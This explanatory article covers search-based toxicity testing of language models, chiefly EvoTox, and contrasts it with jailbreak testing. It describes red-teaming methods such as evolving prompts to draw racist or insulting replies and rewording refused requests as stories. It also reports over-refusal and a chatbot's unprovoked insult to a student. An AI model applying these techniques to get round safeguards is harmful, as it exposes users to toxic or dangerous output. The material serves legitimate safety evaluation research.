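# Searching for prompts that make language models produce toxic text, and how this differs from jailbreak testing

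## What are toxic output, safety training and a jailbreak?

Search-based toxicity testing searches automatically for prompts that make a language model reply with insulting, hateful or otherwise offensive text. A program sends the model a prompt and passes the reply to a toxicity classifier, a second model that scores how toxic a text is, usually from 0 to 1. The program keeps the prompts whose replies scored highest, varies them and starts again. Jailbreak testing measures how often, or with how much effort, someone can get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Both are forms of red teaming. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In both kinds of testing,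 the model being tested is called the target model.

### From prompt to reply

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. From the prompt and the text written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt gives the same reply. Chatbots more often sample, which means drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, and a single different word near the start can change the rest of the reply. The same prompt can therefore produce many different replies, and one that gets nine civil answers may get an insult on the tenth try. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, which introduced the search-based toxicity tester EvoTox, Corbo, Bancale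 and colleagues (2025) sample on purpose, because varied replies give a test more chances to find a toxic one.

A model's insults come from its training data. Developers first train the model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and it picks up the prejudices in that text. They can filter out the worst of the text beforehand with rules and heuristics. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse some requests and to avoid harmful or offensive replies. As Vassilev and colleagues describe the usual pipeline, developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good assistant replies. People then compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the target model towards replies with a high predicted reward.

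A refusal is a reply, made of tokens like any other, in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. Safety training raises the probability of "I'm sorry" after certain kinds of prompt, but it doesn't give the model a rule to look up, so a model may answer when it should refuse or refuse when it should answer. Corbo and colleagues say alignment (the broader name for this kind of training) is not a definitive solution, since aligned models still produce toxic text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes over-refusal, in which some models turn down harmless requests, often because of a surface cue such as a word that usually appears in dangerous ones.

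### Toxic, offensive and hateful text

Researchers use "toxic", "offensive" and "hateful" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and is closing at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. Besides the general toxicity score, the classifier can return separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

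For offensive language, many researchers use the definition that Zampieri and colleagues wrote in 2019 for OLID, a dataset of labelled posts. As reproduced in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the definition counts a post as offensive if it contains profanity, an insult, a threat or a targeted offence, whether veiled or direct. It doesn't require that the post make anyone leave a discussion, and it counts profanity even without a target.

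The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. It adds that international human rights law has no universal definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots into 14 elements. In its scheme, offensive language is communication that has malevolent content and a target. Hate speech is the kind of offensive language in which the attack is based on characteristics attributed to a group and shared among its members, so a good deal of offensive language is not hate speech.

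*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, includes several cases that show where the definitions differ. Swearing on finding that you have forgotten your keys is offensive under the OLID definition because of the swear word, but Melis and colleagues' scheme would not count it because it has no target, and it is unlikely to drive anyone out of a discussion. Telling another person that you find them sickening is offensive and toxic, but it is not hate speech, because it attacks an individual rather than a group. Saying that you would rather die than date a member of some ethnic group is offensive, toxic and hate speech, though a list of swear words would miss it. Quoting a hateful sentence in order to condemn it is not hateful, but a keyword filter would flag it. Röttger and colleagues label abuse of artists as a class non-hateful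 because a profession is not a protected group. A sneering dismissal of a beginner's question could be toxic while containing no profanity, threat or clear insult.

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) asked people to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They took tweets containing terms from a public lexicon of hate speech and had at least three people judge each one, with instructions to consider the context as well as the words. By majority vote, the judges labelled only 5 percent of 24,802 tweets hate speech, 76 percent merely offensive, and the rest neither. They tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful, but sexist words as only offensive.

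*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) calls toxicity subjective because such differences depend on the reader's background and demographics and on the context. It defines toxicity to include hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, whereas Hartmann and colleagues treat toxicity and hate speech as related but distinct. Two tests that both report "toxicity" may therefore be counting different things. The broad sense, in which a text is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or hateful, is closest to what most search-based tests try to measure.

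### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Suppose a user asks how to break into a company's network and the model declines. If the user then asks for the same instructions as part of a story and the model writes them out, the story request is a jailbreak. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, in which changing how a request is presented makes the model less likely to refuse, even though the harmful intent is the same. The paper proposes training the model to refuse the disguised request as it would the plain one.

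Over-refusal seems to be the opposite failure, in which the model declines a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, rather than complying with a dangerous request that resembles a harmless one. Both failures suggest that refusals depend partly on wording, although developers meant them to depend on intent.

The definition also excludes some things that people loosely call jailbreaks. If a model answers the plain request at once, it has not been jailbroken, because there was no refusal to get around. Retraining a model with public weights until it stops refusing defeats its safety training without a prompt, and Vassilev and colleagues give this a separate name, fine-tuning circumvention. The definition does not mention rudeness, so a successful jailbreak may produce courteous instructions. A toxic reply may also follow a question that no model was trained to refuse.

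### Tay and the limits of hand-written tests

Tay is the standard early example of a chatbot turning toxic in public. Microsoft unveiled it on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that by Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for the bot's "offensive and hurtful tweets". Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

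*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the limits of writing test prompts by hand. Testers find the failures they think of, and hiring them is expensive, which restricts the number and variety of tests.

HateCheck gives an idea of the labour involved, although it tests hate speech detectors, not chatbots. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the research literature and interviewed 21 staff members of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They then listed 59 abilities a detector might need and kept 29. They wrote templates and individual sentences for each, trained ten annotators, and had five of them check every case. The result was 3,728 short English test cases. The labels are very reliable, but this is partly because the team left out content people disagree about, such as humour.

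Perez and colleagues had a language model write the tests instead. One model generated questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million generated questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7 percent. They compared these questions with 2,598 that paid human adversaries had written to provoke chatbots. Of the human questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of the generated ones. People told to provoke a chatbot evidently tend to write offensive questions, so they may miss inoffensive ones that draw offensive replies. Perez and colleagues saw automated and human testing as complementary, and warned that biases in the generating model and the classifier would leave gaps in the automated tests.

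### Search and its fitness function

Generating half a million questions and filtering the answers is wasteful if 96 percent of the questions produce no toxic answer. A search instead uses the results of one round to decide what to try in the next. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs this way. The number that a search is designed to raise is called its fitness function. EvoSuite, for example, evolves tests for Java programs, and its fitness function measures code coverage, or how much of the code the tests run.

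In toxicity testing the fitness function is usually the toxicity score of the target model's reply. If x is a prompt, p(y | x) the target model's distribution of replies to it, and s the classifier's score, then the fitness of x is

f(x) = s(y), with y drawn from p(y | x).

The search begins with a seed prompt. A prompt generator, usually another language model, produces several rewrites of it. The target model answers each one, and the classifier scores the answers. Suppose the answer to the seed scored 0.10 and the answers to three rewrites score 0.08, 0.22 and 0.15. The search keeps the rewrite that scored 0.22, and the prompt generator then rewrites that prompt. If no rewrite had reached 0.10, a search like the one Corbo and colleagues use would have kept the seed and tried again. The search stops when it reaches a set score or a maximum number of tests.

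Fitness depends on the target model, so a prompt that scores high on one model may score low on another. Because y is a random draw, the same prompt can also score differently each time. The loop is not specific to toxicity. AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method that Corbo and colleagues compared with their tool, also evolves prompts, but its fitness function favours prompts likely to get a reply without the marks of a refusal.

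### What the tester can see

A search also depends on how much access the tester has to the target model. In white-box testing, the tester has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt would alter the probability of a given reply. In black-box testing, the tester can only send prompts and read the text that the model returns. Grey-box testing lies between the two. Corbo and colleagues use the term for methods that need the probabilities of individual tokens but not the weights, while Vassilev and colleagues apply it to any partial knowledge of the system.

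Token probabilities make a considerable difference when a model refuses, because a search can use them to detect that a rewritten prompt has made compliance slightly more likely even though the model still declines. A black-box search that scores only the text of the reply would give two refusals low scores, with little indication of which prompt came closer.

These labels describe what a test uses, so a model with public weights can still be tested as a black box. Corbo and colleagues treated DeepSeekV3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, as a black box to imitate someone testing a closed commercial system. They had to leave AutoDAN out of that comparison because it needs the model's token probabilities.

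## How does testing for toxicity differ from testing for jailbreaks?

An exchange with a chatbot can involve a toxic reply, a jailbreak, both or neither, as these four cases show.

| | The reply is not toxic | The reply is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard bypassed | A student asks a chatbot about the problems of old age and gets a civil answer. | A student asks about the problems of old age, and the chatbot tells him that he is worthless and should die. |
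| Safeguard bypassed | A model refuses to explain how to break into a company's network, then gives courteous instructions when the user asks for them as part of a story. | A model refuses to write a hateful campaign speech, then writes one when the user presents the request differently. |

Toxicity tests count both cases in the right-hand column, and jailbreak tests count both cases in the bottom row.

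In November 2024, a 29-year-old student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework on the challenges facing ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and asked him to die. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply nonsensical and said it broke company policy. Some forum users suspected that someone had manipulated the chatbot. The student said he had done nothing to provoke it, and Google did not answer specific questions about manipulation. Google says Gemini has filters against disrespectful and violent conversations. On the student's account, this safeguard failed without anyone bypassing it, because he had asked for nothing that the model should refuse.

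Safeguards can fail by chance on dangerous requests too. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to four open models. When the software always picked the most probable token, no model gave a harmful answer. The researchers then followed a limited set of other likely continuations and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for a Mistral model. A user who sends the Mistral model the same harmful request several times may therefore get a harmful answer without a jailbreak.

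A toxicity classifier has little to detect in politely worded instructions for a crime, and its scores can differ widely from those of a safety classifier. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) describes a case in which a Llama 2 model responded to a pornographic prompt with an invitation to click on a link. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, gave the exchange a score of 0.97, while Perspective API, which measures toxicity, gave it 0.02. The paper presents this as one of the cases on which the two classifiers disagreed most, so it is not typical.

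### What counts as a success

A toxicity classifier usually receives only the reply, y, and gives it a score, s(y). A jailbreak grader also needs the original request. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, writes the verdict as E(q, y), where q is the original harmful question and y is the reply to the disguised version. The same reply can therefore be a success for one question and a failure for another. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard jailbreak benchmark, instructs its grader not to count a harmful output that isn't an instance of the requested behaviour. If someone asks how to launder money and the model only swears at them, a toxicity test counts the reply as toxic, but HarmBench doesn't count it as a successful jailbreak.

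Jailbreak testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. Early studies counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, a method that is easy to apply but overstates the number of successes. One of the datasets that Mu used contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them an explicit refusal. Human judges classed only 73 as successful jailbreaks, and the other 257 did not give the attacker what he wanted.

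Some jailbreak studies use a toxicity classifier to grade responses. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a scheme in which a Perspective API score above 0.7 means the content is clearly harmful and a score below 0.3 usually means it is benign. It adds that the classifier tends to give longer texts lower scores. A long, polite set of instructions for a crime would probably pass as benign under this scheme.

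Newer graders measure how fully a reply fulfils the request. StrongReject gives refusals zero and scores other replies on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Mu compared six graders with human labels on two datasets, and JADES did best, matching them on 92.3 percent of one and 95.2 percent of the other. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, matched human labels on 85.5 percent of the 330 replies that were not refusals, but people agreed with only 64.7 percent of the successes it reported. Jailbreak scores can therefore also be wrong, but about whether an answer is useful to an attacker rather than whether it is offensive.

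### The starting prompts and the assumed user

A jailbreak test starts with requests that a model should refuse and varies how the user presents them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* paired 100 harmful requests from HarmBench with disguised versions and set aside another 100 for testing. The underlying request has to stay the same so that the grader can compare the reply with it.

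A toxicity search does not have to preserve an original request. Shelar and Desell (2025) give an example from *ToxSearch*, a black-box search tool, in which one negation changed a question about using game theory to avoid being manipulated in a business deal into one about using it to deceive the other side. The search can keep the new question if the reply scores higher for toxicity, even though it is a different request that a different sort of person would make.

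The two kinds of test are also designed with different users in mind. Corbo and colleagues want EvoTox to imitate natural, day-to-day conversation, in which a toxic reply harms people as soon as they read it. Jailbreak testers imagine an attacker who will try many prompts to get what they want and may later use the answer to do harm. The natural measure of toxicity is how often ordinary users get a toxic reply, while for jailbreaks it is how much time or money an attacker needs.

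Many current jailbreak tests measure the second of these, what it costs an attacker to get dangerous help. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a ranking of four leading models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $58 across all domains and $24 for cyber attacks alone, and the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

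FAR.AI calls these figures a floor, not a certificate of safety. They are based on a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The ranking doesn't count insults, so a model that is extremely expensive to jailbreak could still be rude to students.

### Strings to say and behaviours to carry out

AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou, Wang and colleagues compiled for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains an early form of the distinction. It has 500 "harmful strings" and 500 "harmful behaviours" on the same themes, which range from profanity, threats and discrimination to misinformation and cybercrime. The strings are short texts, averaging 16 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The behaviours are instructions, and an attack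 succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow them. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, describe the strings as text models should not say and the behaviours as requests they should refuse.

Success on one list does not guarantee success on the other. AutoPrompt, an older automatic method, made the small open chat model Vicuna-7B attempt 95 of 100 behaviours but output only 25 of 100 strings. GCG, the method Zou and colleagues introduced, succeeded on 99 behaviours and 88 strings. Against Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 56 behaviours and 57 strings, so the size of the gap depends on the method and the model.

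The harmful strings come closer to toxicity testing because the test looks only at the model's words, not at whether they answer a request. But some of the strings are misinformation or criminal advice, which need not be rude, and a worse insult than the one on the list would not count. Zou and colleagues also chose both the strings and the behaviours because most aligned models will not produce such text when asked directly, so they treated both lists as tests of whether an attack could get round a model's safeguards.

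### Access, natural prompts and objectives

Corbo and colleagues say EvoTox differs from adversarial attacks such as AutoDAN in three ways: it needs less access to the target model, its prompts are more natural, and it maximises toxicity instead of the likelihood of an affirmative answer.

The difference in access does not hold for every jailbreak method. AutoDAN needs token probabilities and GCG needs the weights, but Kapoor and colleagues ran their experiments with PAIR and TAP, two widely used black-box methods. Shelar and Desell describe another, GPTFuzzer, which varies prompts written by people and succeeded more than 85 percent of the time against ChatGPT and Llama 2. Corbo and colleagues' own comparison included 80 ready-made jailbreak templates, which anyone can paste into a chat window.

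How much access a test needs depends on the search method, whether the tester is looking for toxic text or jailbreaks. A method that needs the weights of one model can produce jailbreak prompts that also work on another. Zou and colleagues computed prompts on open models and tried them on closed ones with 388 harmful behaviours. At least one prompt worked for 86.6 percent of the behaviours on GPT-3.5, but for only 2.1 percent on Claude 2. A tester with the weights can also use gradients to search for offensive text, as Zou and colleagues did with the profane and threatening strings in AdvBench.

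Corbo and colleagues have better evidence that their prompts are more natural. They measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model, using a simple model trained on English novels. EvoTox's prompts were about as predictable as the plain questions it started from, and much more predictable than the jailbreak templates or AutoDAN's prompts. They also asked 81 people to compare the fluency of pairs of prompts on a scale from −1 to 1. EvoTox's prompts beat the templates by 0.50 but AutoDAN's by only 0.13, and the raters agreed only slightly on the AutoDAN comparison.

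Other jailbreak methods, however, produce fluent prompts. Li and colleagues trained a model to write attacks in natural language, using at most 128 tokens and penalising improbable text. With 25 tries per request, they got Llama-3.1 8B to comply with all 50 AdvBench behaviours tested. By contrast, ToxSearch, a toxicity search, sometimes deliberately misspells words in its prompts. Fluency is also a weak guide to whether an ordinary person would send a prompt. Few ordinary users would ask how to break into a restricted network, though the question may be in clear English.

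The difference in objective is the best supported. AutoDAN drew the fewest refusals in Corbo and colleagues' experiments, but its prompts led to much less toxic replies than EvoTox's did. An OpenAI study, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), shows even more clearly how much a search's results depend on what it rewards. The researchers trained models to attack GPT-4 Turbo and graded the replies in two ways. One grade came from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for unsafe content, and the other from a yes-or-no question about a specific goal, such as whether the reply explained how to embezzle money.

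An attacker trained on the moderation score alone got unsafe text from the model 96 percent of the time by that score, but met the specific goals 0 percent of the time. Beutel and colleagues then rewarded other attackers equally for both, and these mostly raised the moderation score, reaching the goal at most 15 percent of the time. A moderation score covers more than toxicity, but like a toxicity score, it depends only on the model's reply. A high score of either kind is evidence that the model produced bad text, but very weak evidence that an attacker could get something specific from it.

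### The case against a sharp line

Toxicity tests are hard to separate from jailbreak tests because some toxicity searches start from harmful questions, many of which a model with good safety training should refuse. EvoTox takes its seed prompts from HarmfulQA, a set of about 1,900 harmful questions, one of which asks how to use number theory to get past a firewall. Shelar and Desell combined HarmfulQA with a related set and drew 100 questions from the resulting 2,481.

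EvoTox then prompts its generator for rewrites that may draw racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic replies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an ordinary user in a day-to-day conversation. Corbo and colleagues also use the target model's refusal rate to measure how well a method works, as a jailbreak tester would. Shelar and Desell introduce ToxSearch by citing the need to automatically find prompts that "slip past safety filters".

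Beutel and colleagues come close to treating toxicity testing and jailbreak testing as the same activity. They describe an attacker that sends prompts to a chatbot trained to avoid harmful or offensive replies. A classifier such as Perspective API could judge the results. This setup is nearly the same as search-based toxicity testing, and they call it "similar to past 'jailbreaking' work". In their conclusion, they say "jailbreaking" and "red-teaming" remain broad terms, and methods are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions about which attacks are worth finding.

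Some benchmarks merge the two. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses a judge with a single label, "unsafe compliance", for replies that produce or assist with toxic, harmful or discriminatory content. TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, measures toxicity in jailbroken replies, on the assumption that models normally refuse to write toxic text. That assumption doesn't account for unprovoked insults like Gemini's.

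These are good reasons to doubt researchers' labels for their tools, but the two kinds of testing still differ. A toxicity search doesn't need harmful seeds. Perez and colleagues' generated questions were almost all inoffensive, and they still drew thousands of offensive replies. A harmful seed also doesn't make the result a jailbreak. Suppose a search starts from the question about the firewall and ends with a question that draws a racist remark. The model has said something toxic, but it hasn't explained how to get past the firewall. If the final prompt instead asks for racist text that the model would normally refuse to write, the search has found a jailbreak, though for a different request from the original one. EvoTox's score is the same in both cases. A tester could tell them apart by making the final request in plain words and seeing whether the model refuses.

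Part of the disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. FAR.AI defines it as any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, including filters, monitors and refusal training. A method that reliably gets insults from a model trained to be civil might count as a jailbreak under this definition, but it would not under the narrower one, which requires a request that the model should refuse.

A change that makes a model easier to jailbreak can also make it less likely to use toxic language. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), researchers made models take on different moods and tested them on TrustLLM, a benchmark that combines jailbreak and toxicity tests. Angry models did worse than neutral ones on both. Joyful models were much easier to jailbreak than angry or neutral ones, but they were less likely to use toxic language even after a jailbreak. A single score for "unsafe" replies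 would hide this difference. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, lists toxicity and robustness as separate things to test.

### Offensive text that the user asked for

The two-by-two table has no obvious place for a user who wants to be insulted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, discusses a user who asks for a roast, meaning jokes at their own expense. OpenAI says the model should generally comply, because the user's request takes priority over a default policy against abuse, but that it should prioritize hard safety boundaries when a user asks for help making a bomb.

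When a user asks for a roast, a good one may get a high toxicity score. It bypasses no safeguard, so it would go in the same cell as Gemini's insult to the student, even though only the insult is a failure. Perspective API's definition of toxicity could separate the two, because it covers comments likely to make people leave a discussion, and people who ask for a roast are unlikely to leave when they get one. But a classifier can't make this distinction if it receives only the reply and not the request.

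A search makes this problem worse, because asking for an insult is an easy way to get one. When Li and colleagues trained models to draw out particular strings, some runs settled on prompts that told the target model to repeat the string. A fitness function of the form s(y) does not discourage such prompts, so a toxicity search can fill up with prompts that dictate their own toxic replies. Testers who want to know whether a model is rude to people should report how many of the toxic replies were to prompts that asked for offensive text, or leave those prompts out.

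Hateful text is harder to classify than a roast. The AdvBench behaviours include a request for a political speech that uses hate speech and promotes violence. If a model refuses the plain request but writes the speech when the request is reworded, the result is both toxic and a jailbreak. If it writes the speech at once, the result is toxic but not a jailbreak. A novelist's request for a bigoted speech for a villain falls somewhere in between. The tester can't classify the result from the text alone and has to know what the developer meant the model to refuse. Developers may reasonably disagree about whether it should refuse the novelist.

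## How does an evolutionary search find prompts that draw toxic replies?

EvoTox and ToxSearch are both evolutionary searches, in which the best prompts of one round, or generation, become the parents of the next. The main difference is that EvoTox keeps one prompt at a time, while ToxSearch keeps a growing population.

EvoTox uses a (1+λ) evolution strategy. The 1 is the single parent, and λ is the number of altered copies, or mutants, made from it in each generation. The plus sign means that the parent competes with its own mutants, so one generation of bad mutants can't set the search back. Engineers first used evolution strategies on problems whose solutions are lists of numbers, where a mutation adds a little random noise to each number. Random changes to the words of a sentence mostly produce nonsense, so EvoTox uses a language model to reword the question in a way that still makes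 sense. Corbo and colleagues avoided crossover, the other common evolutionary operation, which combines two parents into one child, because they saw no natural way to apply it to meaningful prompts.

### One generation of EvoTox

EvoTox starts each run with one question from HarmfulQA as the seed prompt. It sends the prompt generator five separate requests to reword the question, one for each kind of toxic reply (homophobic, racist, sexist, insulting and generally toxic). Testers can replace these categories with their own. Corbo and colleagues suggest sarcasm, which could lead to several kinds of toxic reply.

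Each request to the generator contains a few example questions with their rewrites, a technique known as few-shot learning. The examples show the generator what kind of change to make and what format to use, so that a simple text-matching rule can extract the new question from the output. The generator also has instructions to change the question without answering it. It runs in a separate chat from the target, so the same model can fill both roles, which Corbo and colleagues call self-testing.

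EvoTox then sends the five rewrites to the target model and the five replies to Perspective API. The highest of the classifier's six specific scores for each reply, such as those for insult and threat, becomes the prompt's fitness. The researchers also tried the average of the six, which worked less well. A reply has to be offensive in several ways at once to get a high average, while a single strong insult is enough for a high maximum.

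The best rewrite replaces the parent if it scores at least as high. A run stops after ten generations, or 50 tests, because in preliminary runs the average improvement had fallen below 0.01 by then. An archive stores the prompts and replies from every generation, including those that were not selected.

### Two generations with invented numbers

The scores in this table are invented. The seed prompt's reply scored 0.18, and each column gives the score of the reply to one rewrite.

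| Parent | Homophobic | Racist | Sexist | Insulting | Generally toxic | Next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.31 (unchanged) |

In the first generation two rewrites beat the parent, and EvoTox keeps only the better one. It archives the rewrite that scored 0.22 and doesn't rewrite it further, even if a few more changes would have led to a reply that scored 0.60. In the second generation no rewrite reaches 0.31, so the same prompt remains the parent. The generator samples its output, so the next five rewrites will probably be different, and one of them may do better.

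A search like this can get stuck at a prompt whose close rewrites all score lower, even though a quite different prompt would score much higher. In optimisation, such a point is called a local optimum, and a search that has stopped improving is on a plateau.

### Past scores, a history and halving

Corbo and colleagues tried three additions to the basic version. The first, informed evolution, adds the toxicity score of the reply to the parent prompt to each request to the generator. They hoped the generator could then infer which kinds of change work on a particular target model. A single score provides little information, though, because it doesn't show which of the earlier changes helped.

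The second addition, stateful evolution, gives the generator a history of the last five steps. Without this history, the generator treats every request as new and may repeat a change that has already failed.

The third addition is meant to get the search off a plateau. EvoTox halves any score above 0.35, which was the average score at the plateau in the preliminary runs. If s is the original score, the search uses

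s if s ≤ 0.35, and s/2 if s > 0.35.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the parent scores 0.42 and its rewrites score 0.16, 0.33, 0.08, 0.38 and 0.20. Without halving, the search would keep the parent. Halving reduces the parent's score to 0.21 and the 0.38 rewrite's score to 0.19, so the search moves to the rewrite that scored 0.33. That prompt drew a less toxic reply than the parent did, but its descendants may score higher. The archive still holds the prompt that scored 0.42.

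The researchers call this method gaslighting, and they don't discuss one of its side effects. If the rule applies to rewrites as well as parents, as their description implies, the new parent at 0.33 is hard to replace. A rewrite at 0.50 would count as only 0.25, so it would not replace the parent. Only a rewrite that scores between 0.33 and 0.35, or at least 0.66, would. Halving therefore helps a search move on from a prompt above the threshold, but it can trap the search at a prompt just below it.

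### How EvoTox compared with random search

The experiments used five open models released in 2023 and 2024. Four had safety training and served as targets: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeekV3, which range from 7 to 671 billion parameters. The fifth, a version of Vicuna 13B without safety training, only generated prompts. The experiments paired each target with up to three generators (itself, ordinary Vicuna and the uncensored Vicuna), for eleven pairings in total. Corbo and colleagues ran each version of EvoTox 100 times on every pairing, for 5,000 tests per version and pairing.

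For comparison, random search drew questions from HarmfulQA at random, sent them to the target unchanged and recorded the highest score, with the same limit of 50 tests per run. The researchers measured the difference with the Vargha–Delaney effect size. This is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 means no difference. Every version of EvoTox scored above 0.9 against random search on every pairing. The highest value was 1.0, meaning that practically every EvoTox run beat every random one. The jailbreak prompts in the comparison also drew replies that were less toxic on average than EvoTox's, although their best scores were higher on some pairings.

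An effect size measures how reliably one method beats another, but not by how much. If one method's runs always ended at 0.35 and another's always ended at 0.30, the first would have an effect size of 1.0 against the second. The plateau of 0.35 suggests that many EvoTox runs ended with moderate scores, although human raters found a sample of the replies very toxic.

Random search is also a weak control for the evolutionary part of the method. EvoTox both uses a language model to write rewrites likely to draw racist, sexist or insulting replies and selects among the results over ten generations, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. A better control would take the highest score from 50 such rewrites of the seed, written by the same generator without selection. The average score rose over the generations, but the best score so far rises with more attempts under any method.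 The experiment gives strong evidence that EvoTox as a whole finds more toxic replies than unaltered harmful questions do, but much weaker evidence that evolution is the reason.

### Which versions did best

The basic version, the version with past scores, and the version with past scores and halving did about equally well. Only one of the 33 comparisons between them, across eleven pairings of target and generator, reached the usual level of statistical significance. It favoured past scores with halving over the basic version, with DeepSeekV3 as the target and Vicuna as the generator. One significant result among 33 could easily be chance.

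Corbo and colleagues nevertheless found that the additions produced higher top scores. The basic version had the highest single score in 9 percent of cases, the version with past scores in 36 percent, and the version that also halved scores in 54 percent. These figures match one, four and six of the eleven pairings. Each top score is the best result of 100 runs, so one lucky run can decide it. A tester who wants only the worst reply a model will give might still prefer halving, but the evidence for it is weak.

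Adding the history made the search clearly worse. With all three additions, EvoTox did worse than the other versions on ten of the eleven pairings, with medium to large effect sizes. Corbo and colleagues suggest that the long input overwhelmed the generator's attention. The one exception was DeepSeekV3 acting as its own generator, where the history made no difference, although it did harm when either Vicuna model wrote the prompts for DeepSeekV3. This fits their explanation, because the generator has to read the history and DeepSeekV3 is about 50 times the size of Vicuna. It is only one pairing, but it suggests that a history may hurt larger generators less.

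The choice of generator mattered more than most of the additions. The uncensored Vicuna did significantly better than self-testing, with a medium effect size, and its scores rose faster over the generations. Size alone did not help, since neither ordinary Vicuna nor DeepSeekV3 was consistently better than the smaller generators. A likely explanation is that a generator with safety training sometimes refuses to write an offensive question or tones it down. If so, EvoTox's scores depend partly on the generator's safety training, and scores from different generators can't be compared.

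### Time and the most exploited categories

The target's reply was the slowest step in each test, with a median of about 10 seconds. The classifier took about 0.1 seconds, and writing the prompt usually took somewhere in between. Compared with methods that take ready-made prompts from a dataset, EvoTox took on average 22 percent longer with Mistral as the target, 27 percent with Llama 3 and 35 percent with Vicuna. Corbo and colleagues left DeepSeekV3 out because they used it over the internet and so could not separate the model's speed from network delays.

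With the extra time, random search could have run roughly 61 to 68 tests instead of 50. The additional tests would probably not have closed the gap, since nearly every EvoTox run beat nearly every random run.

The researchers also counted how often each of the five kinds of rewrite won. Equal performance would have given each kind 20 percent of the wins. Racist rewrites won most often against Llama 3 and Mistral, with up to about 32 percent of the wins, and homophobic rewrites won most often against Vicuna and DeepSeekV3, with up to about 30 percent. For every model, sexist rewrites came third, with up to 20 percent, and generally toxic ones came last, with no more than 15 percent.

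Corbo and colleagues conclude that racism and homophobia are the models' most common weaknesses, and that developers could use such results to choose examples for further training. But a kind of rewrite can also succeed because the generator is good at writing it, or because the classifier gives higher scores to replies that mention certain groups. The counts show which requests worked best for this combination of generator, target and classifier. Before using them to retrain a model, a developer should check whether the ranking holds with another generator and another classifier.

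### ToxSearch and its growing population

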